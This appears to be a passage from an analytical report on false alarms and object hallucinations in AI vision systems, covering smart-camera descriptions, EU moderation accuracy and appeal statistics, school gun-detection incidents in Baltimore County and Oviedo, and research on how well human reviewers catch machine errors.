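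Dave Crosby, a co-founder of Wyze, told the Journal that the descriptions are usually accurate and improve with user feedback, but that the models still have billions of unusual scenarios to learn. A Ring spokesman said descriptions may occasionally be imprecise and the company uses customers' input to refine its model. Google told Whitwam that accuracy depends partly on the visual detail in the clip, that Gemini can make "inferential mistakes", and that the company was investing heavily in better identification. None of these replies included an error rate.

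Google asks owners on its help page to rate each description with a thumbs up or down, so it has some data on errors. Owners probably rate strange descriptions more often than dull ones, though. Google told Whitwam that subscribers can't get the basic notification without the generated description, although they can turn off alerts about people.

Wyze says it has more than 13 million users, and Ring says that more than 100 million Ring and Blink devices are active worldwide. We can't tell from either number how many cameras produce descriptions. Wyze sells the descriptions as part of a $19.99 monthly package, and Ring would not disclose how many customers use its AI.

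### Why the complaints don't give an error rate

Let *D* be the number of descriptions that owners receive, *e* the share that are wrong, and *s* the share of wrong ones that somebody makes public. The number of public complaints is then

$$K = D \cdot e \cdot s$$

and only *K* is known, at best. If five million cameras each produced ten descriptions a day, an error rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 5,000 wrong descriptions daily. A newspaper could easily fill an article from those, and it could fill the same article if one description in ten were wrong.

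The share *s* also varies with the kind of error. An alert about a bear that isn't there is funny enough to post, but few owners would bother to report that the camera called a Toyota a Tesla. Missed objects are the least likely to be reported, because an owner who reads "garden tool" has no reason to open the clip. The complaints therefore make false alarms look more common relative to misses than they are.

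Some reported errors may come from software other than the model. In Digital Camera World's *Ring cameras now have AI commentary*, a reviewer received a description of a person on the sidewalk "with a tumbler" for a clip of someone pushing a stroller. Further down the list, a clip of a man looking at his phone had a description of a person with a stroller. The reviewer wondered whether the captions were out of sync. If so, the model described the stroller correctly and other software attached the description to the wrong clip.

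Professional reviews have the same gap. Tuohy reports the two major errors without giving the total number of alerts, and doesn't define what 80% of a summary means. Tom's Guide's *Google vs. Ring vs. Arlo* compared six brands and rated Google's descriptions the best, calling them "pretty accurate", and Wyze's somewhat behind, but it didn't count errors. It also states that Blink has no generative features, although its price table lists a "Plus AI" plan for Blink and the Journal quotes Blink's descriptions.

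These accounts show that the errors happen to paying customers in ordinary homes, not only on pictures that researchers picked to cause them. They also suggest looking for errors in clips with reflections, lights at night or pets. Google's $20 plan keeps clips for 60 days, so an owner could estimate the actual rate by checking 300 in a row, including some from days when nobody was home. Finding no invented person would put the rate for that house below about 1%, though this limit would be somewhat higher if many of the clips showed the same scene.

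### Accuracy figures from platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on their moderation, and a common template, first used for July to December 2025, includes the accuracy, precision and recall of automated systems. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures published by eight large platforms. The last column below is calculated from the platforms' precision and recall.

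| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Lowest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 50.9% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 71.4% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 85.5% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 89.5% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 89.6% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
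| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 96.2% |

Facebook's 96% precision means about one automated action in 25 was wrong. The platforms can't all have calculated their figures the same way, so the figures are less reassuring than they look.

For a given precision *P* and recall *R*, accuracy is lowest when the test contains no harmless posts that the software correctly left alone. It then equals

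$$A_{\min} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{R}-1}$$

Snapchat reported an accuracy of 84%, but its other two figures imply a minimum of 89.6%. The three can't describe the same set of decisions unless Snapchat defines accuracy differently. They may be averages over countries or types of content.

TikTok's accuracy is almost exactly at the minimum, which would mean that the calculation included hardly any harmless posts that were left online. Its recall may also not be the share of all violating posts that the software found. It is close to the share of TikTok's removals that were automatic, which was 94.1% in the first half of 2026 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Before the common template, TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for January to June 2025. The drop to 91.8% in the next six months is probably due more to a new definition than to worse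 software.

Facebook and YouTube evidently included the many harmless posts in their accuracy figures. YouTube's automated systems caught only 0.15% of violating user posts but still had an accuracy of 98.9%, because only about 1% of the posts in the calculation broke the rules. Software that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy. If Facebook's accuracy was at least 99.5% before rounding, its software acted wrongly on at most about 0.02% of harmless posts, which is a low rate.

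Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, similarly measures its errors against a total so large that the rate looks small. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on the two platforms. People post hundreds of billions of items there each quarter, and 0.1% of just 100 billion is 100 million. Meta also reports that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

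### Reversals on appeal

Platforms also publish how often they restore a post after its author complains. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in the law's first two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

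Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) breaks the numbers down by rule for January to June 2025. Automated systems made 86% of the 14.3 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU. The percentages below are calculated from Meta's counts.

| Reason for removal | Removals appealed | Appeals that restored the post | Removals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 21% | 59% | 12.7% |
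| Violent and graphic content | 24% | 52% | 12.3% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 18% | 46% | 8.2% |
| Bullying and harassment | 17% | 21% | 3.4% |
| Hateful conduct | 15% | 16% | 2.4% |
| All reasons | 10% | 37% | 3.9% |

The percentages are approximate because some appeals concern posts removed before January, and they don't show how many removals were wrong. The error rate would be 3.9% if every restored post had been removed by mistake and every removal that nobody appealed was correct, but 37% if unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true rate is probably much closer to 3.9%, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, and nearly half of the removals were for spam.

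Even 3.9% is higher than the 3% error rate that Instagram's precision implies for the following six months, although an outsider would expect appeals to reveal only some of the errors. The two figures cover different periods, and the precision figure covers only automated decisions.

Meta reports an automation overturn rate, the share of automatic removals that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Instagram posts, it ranged from 6.1% in Spanish to 22.1% in Danish. Meta cautions that some restored posts had not been removed in error, and that some mistaken removals are never reversed.

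### Picking out the image decisions

Nobody outside the platforms can separate decisions about images from other decisions. Platforms report accuracy by language or by country, not by type of content. They also have to file a record of each decision in a public EU database, which has a field for content type, but Trujillo and colleagues found that much of the data in that field is useless. Pinterest entered "other" for every decision and nearly always added the label "Pin", which can mean an image or a video. Meta also entered "other" in more than three-quarters of its records, and those entries concern accounts.

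Instagram's categories allow a rough comparison between errors on images and errors on text. According to Meta's report, nudity generally doesn't involve language, and Instagram reversed removals for nudity and graphic violence far more often than removals for bullying or hate. Its software might be worse with pictures, but high reversal rates can also have causes unrelated to detection. The highest rate, 78% of appeals, was for intellectual property, where the dispute is usually about who owns the material.

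The nudity reversals also combine hallucinations, where there was no nudity, with cases where the nudity was real but allowed by the rules, such as in a painting.

It is also unclear how many of these decisions came from vision-language models. Meta's report lists limits on how fast an account can post, software that matches copies of known material, and AI that works on text, images, audio and video. If a harmless photograph gets onto the list of banned material, the matching software will typically remove every copy until someone rechecks the entry.

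AI is likely to make a growing share of moderation decisions. Meta wrote in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement, and Drecksler (2026) reports that the company cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 in March to roughly 5,900, in line with its plan to shift the work to AI. For each image they restore, appeals staff could record whether the software had reported something that wasn't in it, which would give the first public count of object hallucinations in moderation.

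## Cases of people searched, locked down or accused

A wrong description from a home camera usually worries the owner for only a few minutes. The consequences are far worse when a false report reaches the police, and the best-documented examples come from gun-detection software in American schools. Omnilert and ZeroEyes make the two main systems, and it isn't clear from public accounts whether either is a vision-language model. The cases therefore show how people respond to a false report of a gun, but they can't be used to estimate how often vision-language models make one.

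### Kenwood High School, October 20, 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while they waited for a ride home after football practice. The school system had introduced Omnilert's software in 2023 to search the images from its existing cameras for guns.

Two groups review what the software flags before anyone is supposed to call the police. Omnilert's monitoring staff look first and forward anything that might be a gun. Safety staff in the school system's central office then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

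The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
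| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The review took two minutes, and the police arrived 17 minutes after it had ended.

According to the students' legal complaint, as summarized in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars then pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks. Early news reports mentioned handcuffs only for Allen. As the officers left, one thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

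The officers then gathered around the picture from the alert. Body-camera footage in WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* shows several of them concluding that the object looked more like a bag than a weapon. They had just searched Allen and found no gun, so the picture was easier for them to judge than for anyone who had seen it earlier. But the three officials who cancelled the alert had reached the same conclusion within two minutes without a search, while Omnilert's staff had passed the picture on.

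People also treated the alert as more certain as they passed it on. It began as a picture for review, but the first officer at the school was responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

Allen told WMAR-2 News that he no longer felt safe waiting outside after practice, especially when eating or drinking, and stayed indoors until his ride came. His grandfather, Lamont Davis, told The Banner, a local news outlet, that a month after the search Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him. Davis's wife, whose first child died from a shotgun wound, could not talk about the search without crying.

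### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints. Its November 2025 report includes a finding on how the principal missed the cancellation.

The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The cancellation came as another text message, and investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook it. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

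Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, ten of whom worked for the police department. The school system's description implies that they also received the cancellation. If so, people in the department already knew the alert was false while their colleagues were driving to the school.

School officials told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live. The investigators couldn't confirm this, because nobody produced attendance logs. They recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that month.

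The report also disputes the popular account that the software detected a chip bag as a threat. It states that the software reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which held an item extending slightly beyond the fingers. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds that the object's reflective surface contributed, and an Omnilert spokesperson had earlier attributed the error to the lighting on the bag.

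Under each of these explanations, the software misidentified a real object as a gun, but the cause affects how to test for the error. Photographs of chip bags on a table probably wouldn't reproduce it. A tester would need people holding phones, wallets and snacks at hip height, in evening light.

The finding on racial bias is less convincing. Some complainants claimed that the software targets students of color, and all four boys are Black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at a moving object and doesn't consider race or gender. However, a system can make more errors for one group without receiving any information about race, for instance if it is less accurate on dark skin in dim light. Testing for this would require comparing false alerts between groups of students.

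Davis also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the boys had been white, which no one can determine from findings about the software.

### What "fewer than 1%" means

Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County, according to the inspector general's figures in Matthews's article. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. By these figures, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the school system, and fewer than four required a call.

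The students' lawsuit cites the report as showing that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this overstates the figure, because some alerts were about replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. The French committee drew a similar distinction between wrong alarms and correct but irrelevant ones. The share of alerts that reported a gun when there was nothing like one is unknown.

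These figures are also a reason to doubt the software's confidence scores. According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If nine in ten alerts with such a score involved real guns, far more than 1% of all alerts should have required the police, unless scores that high are very rare. A school official who takes "90%" to mean a nine-in-ten chance of a gun is probably being misled, which is consistent with the earlier calculations for rare objects.

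The Banner reports that staff have received "thousands" of alerts since 2023. If the total was 2,000 over two years, the minimum that fits the word, the central office would have reviewed nearly three alerts a day. Each principal would have seen about one every two months if the alerts were spread evenly over the district's 165 schools. The central reviewers would therefore have had regular practice at rejecting false alerts and the principals very little, which is a good reason to leave the decision with the central office.

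The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so 2,000 alerts in two years would be about one per camera every nine or ten years. Even a rate that low can lead to armed stops in a large district when one false alert gets past the reviewers.

### The lawsuit and the replies

On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. No court has yet ruled on their claims. In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable*, Eberhart (2026) describes the case as a test of such companies' promises of safer schools.

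In *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, blames a series of human failures as well as the software. It alleges that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts, and that Omnilert's staff, the principal and the police all missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun. The complaint alleges that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active.

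The students allege negligence, false imprisonment and unreasonable search. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until the county and schools have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

Omnilert's position has softened since 2025, when the company maintained that the system had operated as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. After the students sued, a spokesman said in TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) that what they went through "should not have happened" and that the company was truly sorry. He stressed that the school system had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled.

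These two positions would be compatible if the only mistakes were made after the cancellation, but Omnilert also had a part in the failure it attributes to others. Omnilert's staff reviewed the picture before the school system did and passed it on. The cancellation that the principal overlooked was also an Omnilert notification, and the inspector general found that the way staff viewed these notifications could contribute to the mistake.

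The school system has defended the software throughout. Days after the incident, its superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program had worked as intended by raising an alert and having people look at it. A spokeswoman for the system told TMZ in November 2026 that all its schools use Omnilert as part of a "multi-tiered approach" to safety. The police department said its officers had responded appropriately and proportionally to the information they had.

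### A clarinet in Oviedo

The designated reviewers rejected the alert at Kenwood, but in the second well-documented case, at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, the company's analysts sent the false report to the police. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1312* dates the Florida incident to December 9, 2025, and The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) draws on the police report.

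The alert described a man in camouflage in the building with a suspected weapon "being held in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school went into lockdown. A police officer searched classrooms but found nobody who matched the description and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument, based on a closer review of the image.

The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy in a military costume with a clarinet. He was dressed as a character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. He told the officer that he hadn't realized he was holding the clarinet in a way that could set off an alert. The police took no further action.

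ZeroEyes, which runs the system, employs people with military or police experience to check what its software flags before sending an alert. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder, told the Post that neither the company nor the school considered the alert a mistake. He said that the boy appeared to be aiming the clarinet at a door and strongly resembled a shooter, and that school and police officials want an alert if there is even "a fraction of a doubt".

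The principal seems to agree, having asked parents in a letter to speak with their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. That request puts the responsibility on a boy who had told the police he was unaware of doing so.

Alaimo's argument is a version of the earlier rule for weighing missed threats against false alarms. If missing a gunman is 10,000 times as bad as a needless lockdown, an analyst should forward any picture with more than about one chance in 10,000 of showing a gunman. Anyone who accepts that weighting also has to accept many false alarms over objects such as clarinets.

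The weak point is the harm a false alarm can do, including the risk that an armed officer who expects a gunman meets a child in camouflage holding something long and dark. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned in the Post's article about that danger and about "alarm fatigue". If people respond more slowly after several false alarms, each one also makes a real attack more dangerous. ZeroEyes suffers little of this harm, so it may favor a different threshold than a parent would.

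Its analysts also work under pressure to agree with the software. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that someone told by a computer that there is a gun, and that seconds may matter, will err on the side of calling the object a weapon. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it.

How both companies count errors also matters to buyers. If an alert is correct whenever the image looked alarming enough to forward, the Kenwood and Oviedo alerts were successes, and a company could truthfully report almost no errors. A false-alarm rate may leave out such cases unless the buyer defines a false alarm as an alert about a gun that was not there.

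### Other false alarms, and real guns

Baltimore County had another false alarm after Kenwood, at Parkville High School. Staff moved students to a supervised area while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*. In 2023, a high school in Clute, Texas, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes falsely reported a person with a rifle.

TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off CurvePoint's Wi-AI detector, which it had agreed to help train, after the system kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The name suggests that Wi-AI senses objects with Wi-Fi signals. If so, its errors have little to do with vision, but schools must also decide whether to keep using any other detector that raises too many false alarms.

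The systems also detect real guns. ZeroEyes told the Post that customers in 48 states use its product and that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. The company gave no comparable count of false alerts, so the precision is unknown. The total also doesn't separate weapons held by attackers from those that posed no threat. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms.

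Julian Jones, a member of the Baltimore County Council, said officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes, but his statement included no details. According to the inspector general's figures, fewer than 1% of alerts required the police. That puts a rough upper limit on such cases of 20 in two years if there were 2,000 alerts, or 90 if there were 9,000. Some of the alerts that required police may have been about replicas.

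Omnilert's software also failed to detect the gun that a 17-year-old used to kill Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, and then himself at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The gunman was too far from the cameras for the software to detect it, according to CNN reporting that the Post cites. In May 2026, an injured student sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system, alleging that Omnilert hadn't adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting and distance limit detection. No court has ruled on that claim either.

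A school that raises the alert threshold to avoid another false alert like the one at Kenwood will make misses like the one at Antioch more likely. Better cameras, or more of them, could reduce misses without changing the threshold, though more cameras would also produce more false alerts.

### The kind of model involved

According to Matthews, Omnilert's software examines footage for objects that resemble firearms, assesses the likelihood of a threat, and sends alerts above a set threshold to the monitoring staff. The Banner adds that it searches images for people and the objects around them. The Post explains that systems like ZeroEyes' usually learn from large collections of sample images, such as pictures of people holding guns. These descriptions fit an object detector with a score and a threshold, but they don't rule out a vision-language model at some stage, since one can also check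 a detector's output.

The phrase about a shouldered rifle in the Oviedo alert reads like a generated caption, but a ZeroEyes analyst could have written it, since the company's analysts review each alert before it goes out.

Ambient.ai's alert about toy blasters, described earlier, came from a platform that runs on a vision-language model, so it is closer to the subject than either school case. It ended harmlessly because a reviewer recognized the toys. If the reviewer had made the same judgment as ZeroEyes' analysts, armed police might have met a group of costumed children.

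A vision-language model could make the later steps worse. The three officials could see from Allen's picture that there was no gun. A written alert such as "a young man in dark clothing is holding a black handgun at his right hip" would be easier to read out over a police radio, but harder to check for anyone who received only the text. The detail would also make the alert more convincing, but no more accurate. Systems that send generated descriptions should therefore always include the picture.

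### Accusations by online platforms

Online platforms also accuse people based on automated image checks. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on two fathers whom Google had accused over medical photographs of their children. One, a San Francisco man the article calls Mark, had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers.

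Two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his email, his photographs and his phone number, because Google was also his phone company. Google reported him to the authorities. The San Francisco police obtained his data and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. The other father, in Houston, had a similar experience.

Platforms find known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, which can't work for a photograph that a parent has just taken because there is no earlier copy to match. To find new images, Google used a classifier, a model that scores images it hasn't seen before, and had a person review what it flagged. Google introduced this tool in 2018, years before the current vision-language models, and it doesn't produce descriptions of images.

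The classifier was also right that the picture showed a naked child. The software and the reviewer had no information about the doctor's appointment that explained the picture. This was therefore a wrongful accusation without object hallucination, and a model that identified every object correctly could have made the same mistake. A policy that permits medical images would help only if the platform could identify which images were medical.

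In the summer of 2025, the BBC reported on Instagram users whose accounts Meta had banned for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them. The users described the distress of being suspected of such a crime, and some had lost years of messages and photographs or income from a business. Meta acknowledged a technical error that affected Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

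The BBC's cases don't show what triggered each ban. The trigger could have been a picture, a caption, a link to another account or a harmless image that someone had added to the list of banned material. The cases do show how serious a false accusation on a platform can be, but they are very weak evidence about errors by vision systems.

The Post reports that students at a Kansas high school sued their district in September 2025 after a monitoring tool falsely flagged art projects as pornography. Here too, the tool may have detected nudity that was actually in a drawing and misclassified it.

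### Where someone could have stopped each chain

In the three best-documented cases, somebody already had the information that would have prevented the harm, or at least shortened it.

| Case | Who passed the false report on | Who had the missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | Omnilert's monitoring staff, then the principal | The central safety office, which had cancelled the alert |
| Oviedo | ZeroEyes' analysts | School staff, who knew it was a dress-up day |
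| Medical photographs | Google's reviewer | The clinic that had asked for the pictures, and later the police |

Baltimore County's main remedy is retraining, which depends on a principal remembering the procedure under stress after perhaps two months without an alert. The district also cannot forbid principals from calling the police, because a principal who sees a real gun through a window must be able to call immediately.

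The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends on its case page, *Omnilert*, that software automatically log cancellations in the police dispatch system. It also recommends that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers and tell the officers when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, the cancellation was 11 minutes old when the principal called, so a dispatcher with such a log could have found it in seconds. Dispatch is a better place to stop a cancelled alert because the principal remains free to report a gun that someone has seen in person.

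Omnilert could also replace the video with a page marked "cancelled" when an alert is cancelled. If the link in the original text message had opened such a page, the principal would almost certainly have noticed the cancellation, even while zoomed in.

The officers had the last chance to limit the harm. The Lawyers' Committee argues that an AI alert alone shouldn't justify a search, and that police shouldn't detain students simply because they are near someone shown in an alert. The officers believed they were facing a gun, so it is debatable whether they could safely have studied the picture before approaching. But the Kenwood alert concerned an object in one student's hand, and according to the complaint, the officers handcuffed and searched that student and three others.

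In Oviedo, ZeroEyes' analysts are unlikely to stop a false report as long as they are told to forward any doubtful image. Someone at the school could have identified the costume if asked, and the dispatchers recognized the instrument once they looked at the image closely. Neither check needs to delay the response to a real attack. A school can lock its doors immediately, which is disruptive but easy to reverse, while a dispatcher examines the image and calls the front office. An armed search for a child in costume risks irreversible harm, so the officer should hear about any doubt before entering the building.

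Google had far more time to decide than the schools did. Nobody's safety depended on how quickly it permanently closed the father's email account, so it could have kept the account suspended until the police finished investigating. When the police cleared him, that was better evidence than Google's classifier or reviewer could provide, but Google still kept the account closed.

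## What human reviewers catch and miss

The officials who checked the Kenwood alert rejected it within two minutes, while ZeroEyes' analysts in the Oviedo case forwarded an alert about a clarinet to the police. Two cases are too few to show how often reviewers catch or miss false alerts. Experiments give some idea, but most took place in hospitals and laboratories. Nobody seems to have published one in which guards check alerts written by a vision-language model.

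### Following a wrong suggestion

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was a real new product. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

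| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is a clear example of automation bias, and the study design is strong because the same radiologists received both correct and incorrect suggestions. The drop in accuracy between the two somewhat overstates the harm, since the correct suggestions probably helped, and a fairer comparison would be with no suggestion at all. But even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

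A guard decides whether an object is there, not how suspicious it looks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* comes closer to that decision. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI marks. Some marks were wrongly placed on harmless variations in the arteries, much as a gun detector might mark a phone. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with these false marks as unremarkable when they read them without the AI, but only 23% when they saw the marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of an effect on the most experienced readers is encouraging but far from settled.

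People without training may follow a machine on very little evidence. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. No one who decided unaided chose person C, but 35% of those who first heard that an AI had chosen C also chose C. They explained that they trusted AI not to make mistakes.

Warning reviewers about AI errors may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people who were warned were less likely to adopt an AI's errors in a simulated medical task. The participants were not experts, and the researchers found no sign that the type of error, false alarm or miss, made a difference.

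### When almost every alert is false

The mammography suggestions were right 38 times out of 50, so the radiologists had good reason to trust them. But fewer than 1% of the gun alerts that reached the Baltimore County school system required the police, and a reviewer with that experience may come to expect the next one to be false too.

Research on visual search suggests that human reviewers miss more targets when targets are rare. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and US airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

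People miss rare targets partly because they become less willing to report them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, searchers report fewer real ones and raise fewer false alarms. They also answer "nothing there" sooner and look at fewer objects in each image.

Automation bias and rare targets therefore have opposite effects on reviewers, and which effect is stronger probably depends on how often the alerts have been right. Reviewers of a fairly accurate system will tend to approve false alerts, while reviewers of a system that is nearly always wrong will tend to dismiss the occasional real gun. Instructions also affect these decisions, since ZeroEyes' analysts forward anything doubtful no matter how rare guns are.

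The comparison isn't exact, because people in most search experiments have to find the target themselves, whereas an alert usually comes with a box or a description that directs the reviewer to it. That should reduce misses caused by not looking at the target, but a reviewer could still look straight at a real pistol and decide it is another phone.

### Checking what a model wrote

The study closest to alarm review is a small experiment by Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* Ten people judged whether each sentence a vision-language model had written about an image matched that image. The results cover 100 false sentences from each of three versions of the model.

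| Version of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | False sentences that people caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
| After training that rewarded correct answers | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
| After training that also penalized hard-to-spot errors more | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

Training the model to be more accurate made its remaining errors harder to catch. Reviewers missed 30% of the original model's false sentences and 40% of the more accurate model's. The more accurate model therefore has to make over a quarter fewer errors for the number of undetected ones to fall. Buyers who upgrade to a more accurate model can't assume that reviewers will catch the same share of its errors.

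To build the training data for the third version, Pang and colleagues had 65 volunteers check image-text pairs, with five people per pair and a limit of 20 seconds. The fewer of the five who noticed an error, the larger the penalty for making it. About 35% of the false items counted as elusive, meaning that most of the five missed the error or they took a long time to find it. For example, calling a cloudy sky clear was an obvious error, but calling a boat wooden was elusive because the image barely shows what the boat is made of.

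Reviewers should find it easier to spot an invented person in an empty yard than a mistake about what a boat is made of. When the software calls a snack bag a gun, the error is harder to catch. It is more like another elusive error, in which the model called a beanie a beret.

The experiment is limited because participants looked at ordinary photographs and their answers had no consequences. The published rates also cover only false sentences, so they don't show how often participants rejected true ones, and someone who called every sentence false would have scored 100%.

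Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured both kinds of error, though for face recognition. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, some of two different people whom a commercial algorithm had wrongly matched and others of the same person. The volunteers weren't told the algorithm's decision, so automation bias could not affect them.

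The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that the algorithms made at a lenient security setting, and 21% of those the algorithms still made at a strict one. They also failed to recognize a third of the true matches. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers more likely to say "different".

Strict settings let fewer errors past human reviewers, although Edakoth and colleagues warn that they make oversight harder. Each error is harder to catch, and reviewers accept about two and a half times as large a share of the false matches. But the strict setting produces about a hundred times fewer false matches, so roughly 40 times fewer get past review. A higher threshold on a gun detector would probably also leave reviewers with harder pictures but fewer mistakes in total, though the detector would also miss more guns.

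At the strict setting, the share of false matches that people accepted also varied nearly twofold among four algorithms of similar accuracy. Buyers of alert systems could make the same comparison by giving their reviewers a sample of each product's false alarms.

### Traffic cameras in Queensland

Queensland, Australia, has one of the few public records of people checking a camera system's reports on a large scale. Its roadside cameras photograph drivers, and software checks the images for mobile phones and unfastened seat belts. According to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, Acusensus developed the cameras, and the state began using them in July 2021. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the software as machine learning and computer vision, which doesn't suggest a vision-language model.

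A person at the outside company that runs the system checks every possible offence the software flags. Two people at the state revenue office then review whatever that person passes on. The table gives the audit's figures for 2024, with the last column calculated from them.

| Stage | Assessments or cases | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewer at the company | 2.7 million | 5% |
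| Two reviewers at the revenue office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | |

The company's reviewers rejected about 2.56 million reports, and the revenue office rejected another 23,000. About one report in 24 led to a fine. Without human review, the state would have had to either fine millions of people wrongly or not use the system.

Not all of those 2.6 million rejections involve hallucinated phones. The audit doesn't break them down by reason, and some photographs may have been too unclear to support a fine. The software also seems to be deliberately set to flag generously, since the Queensland Audit Office says the large number of reviews lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves.

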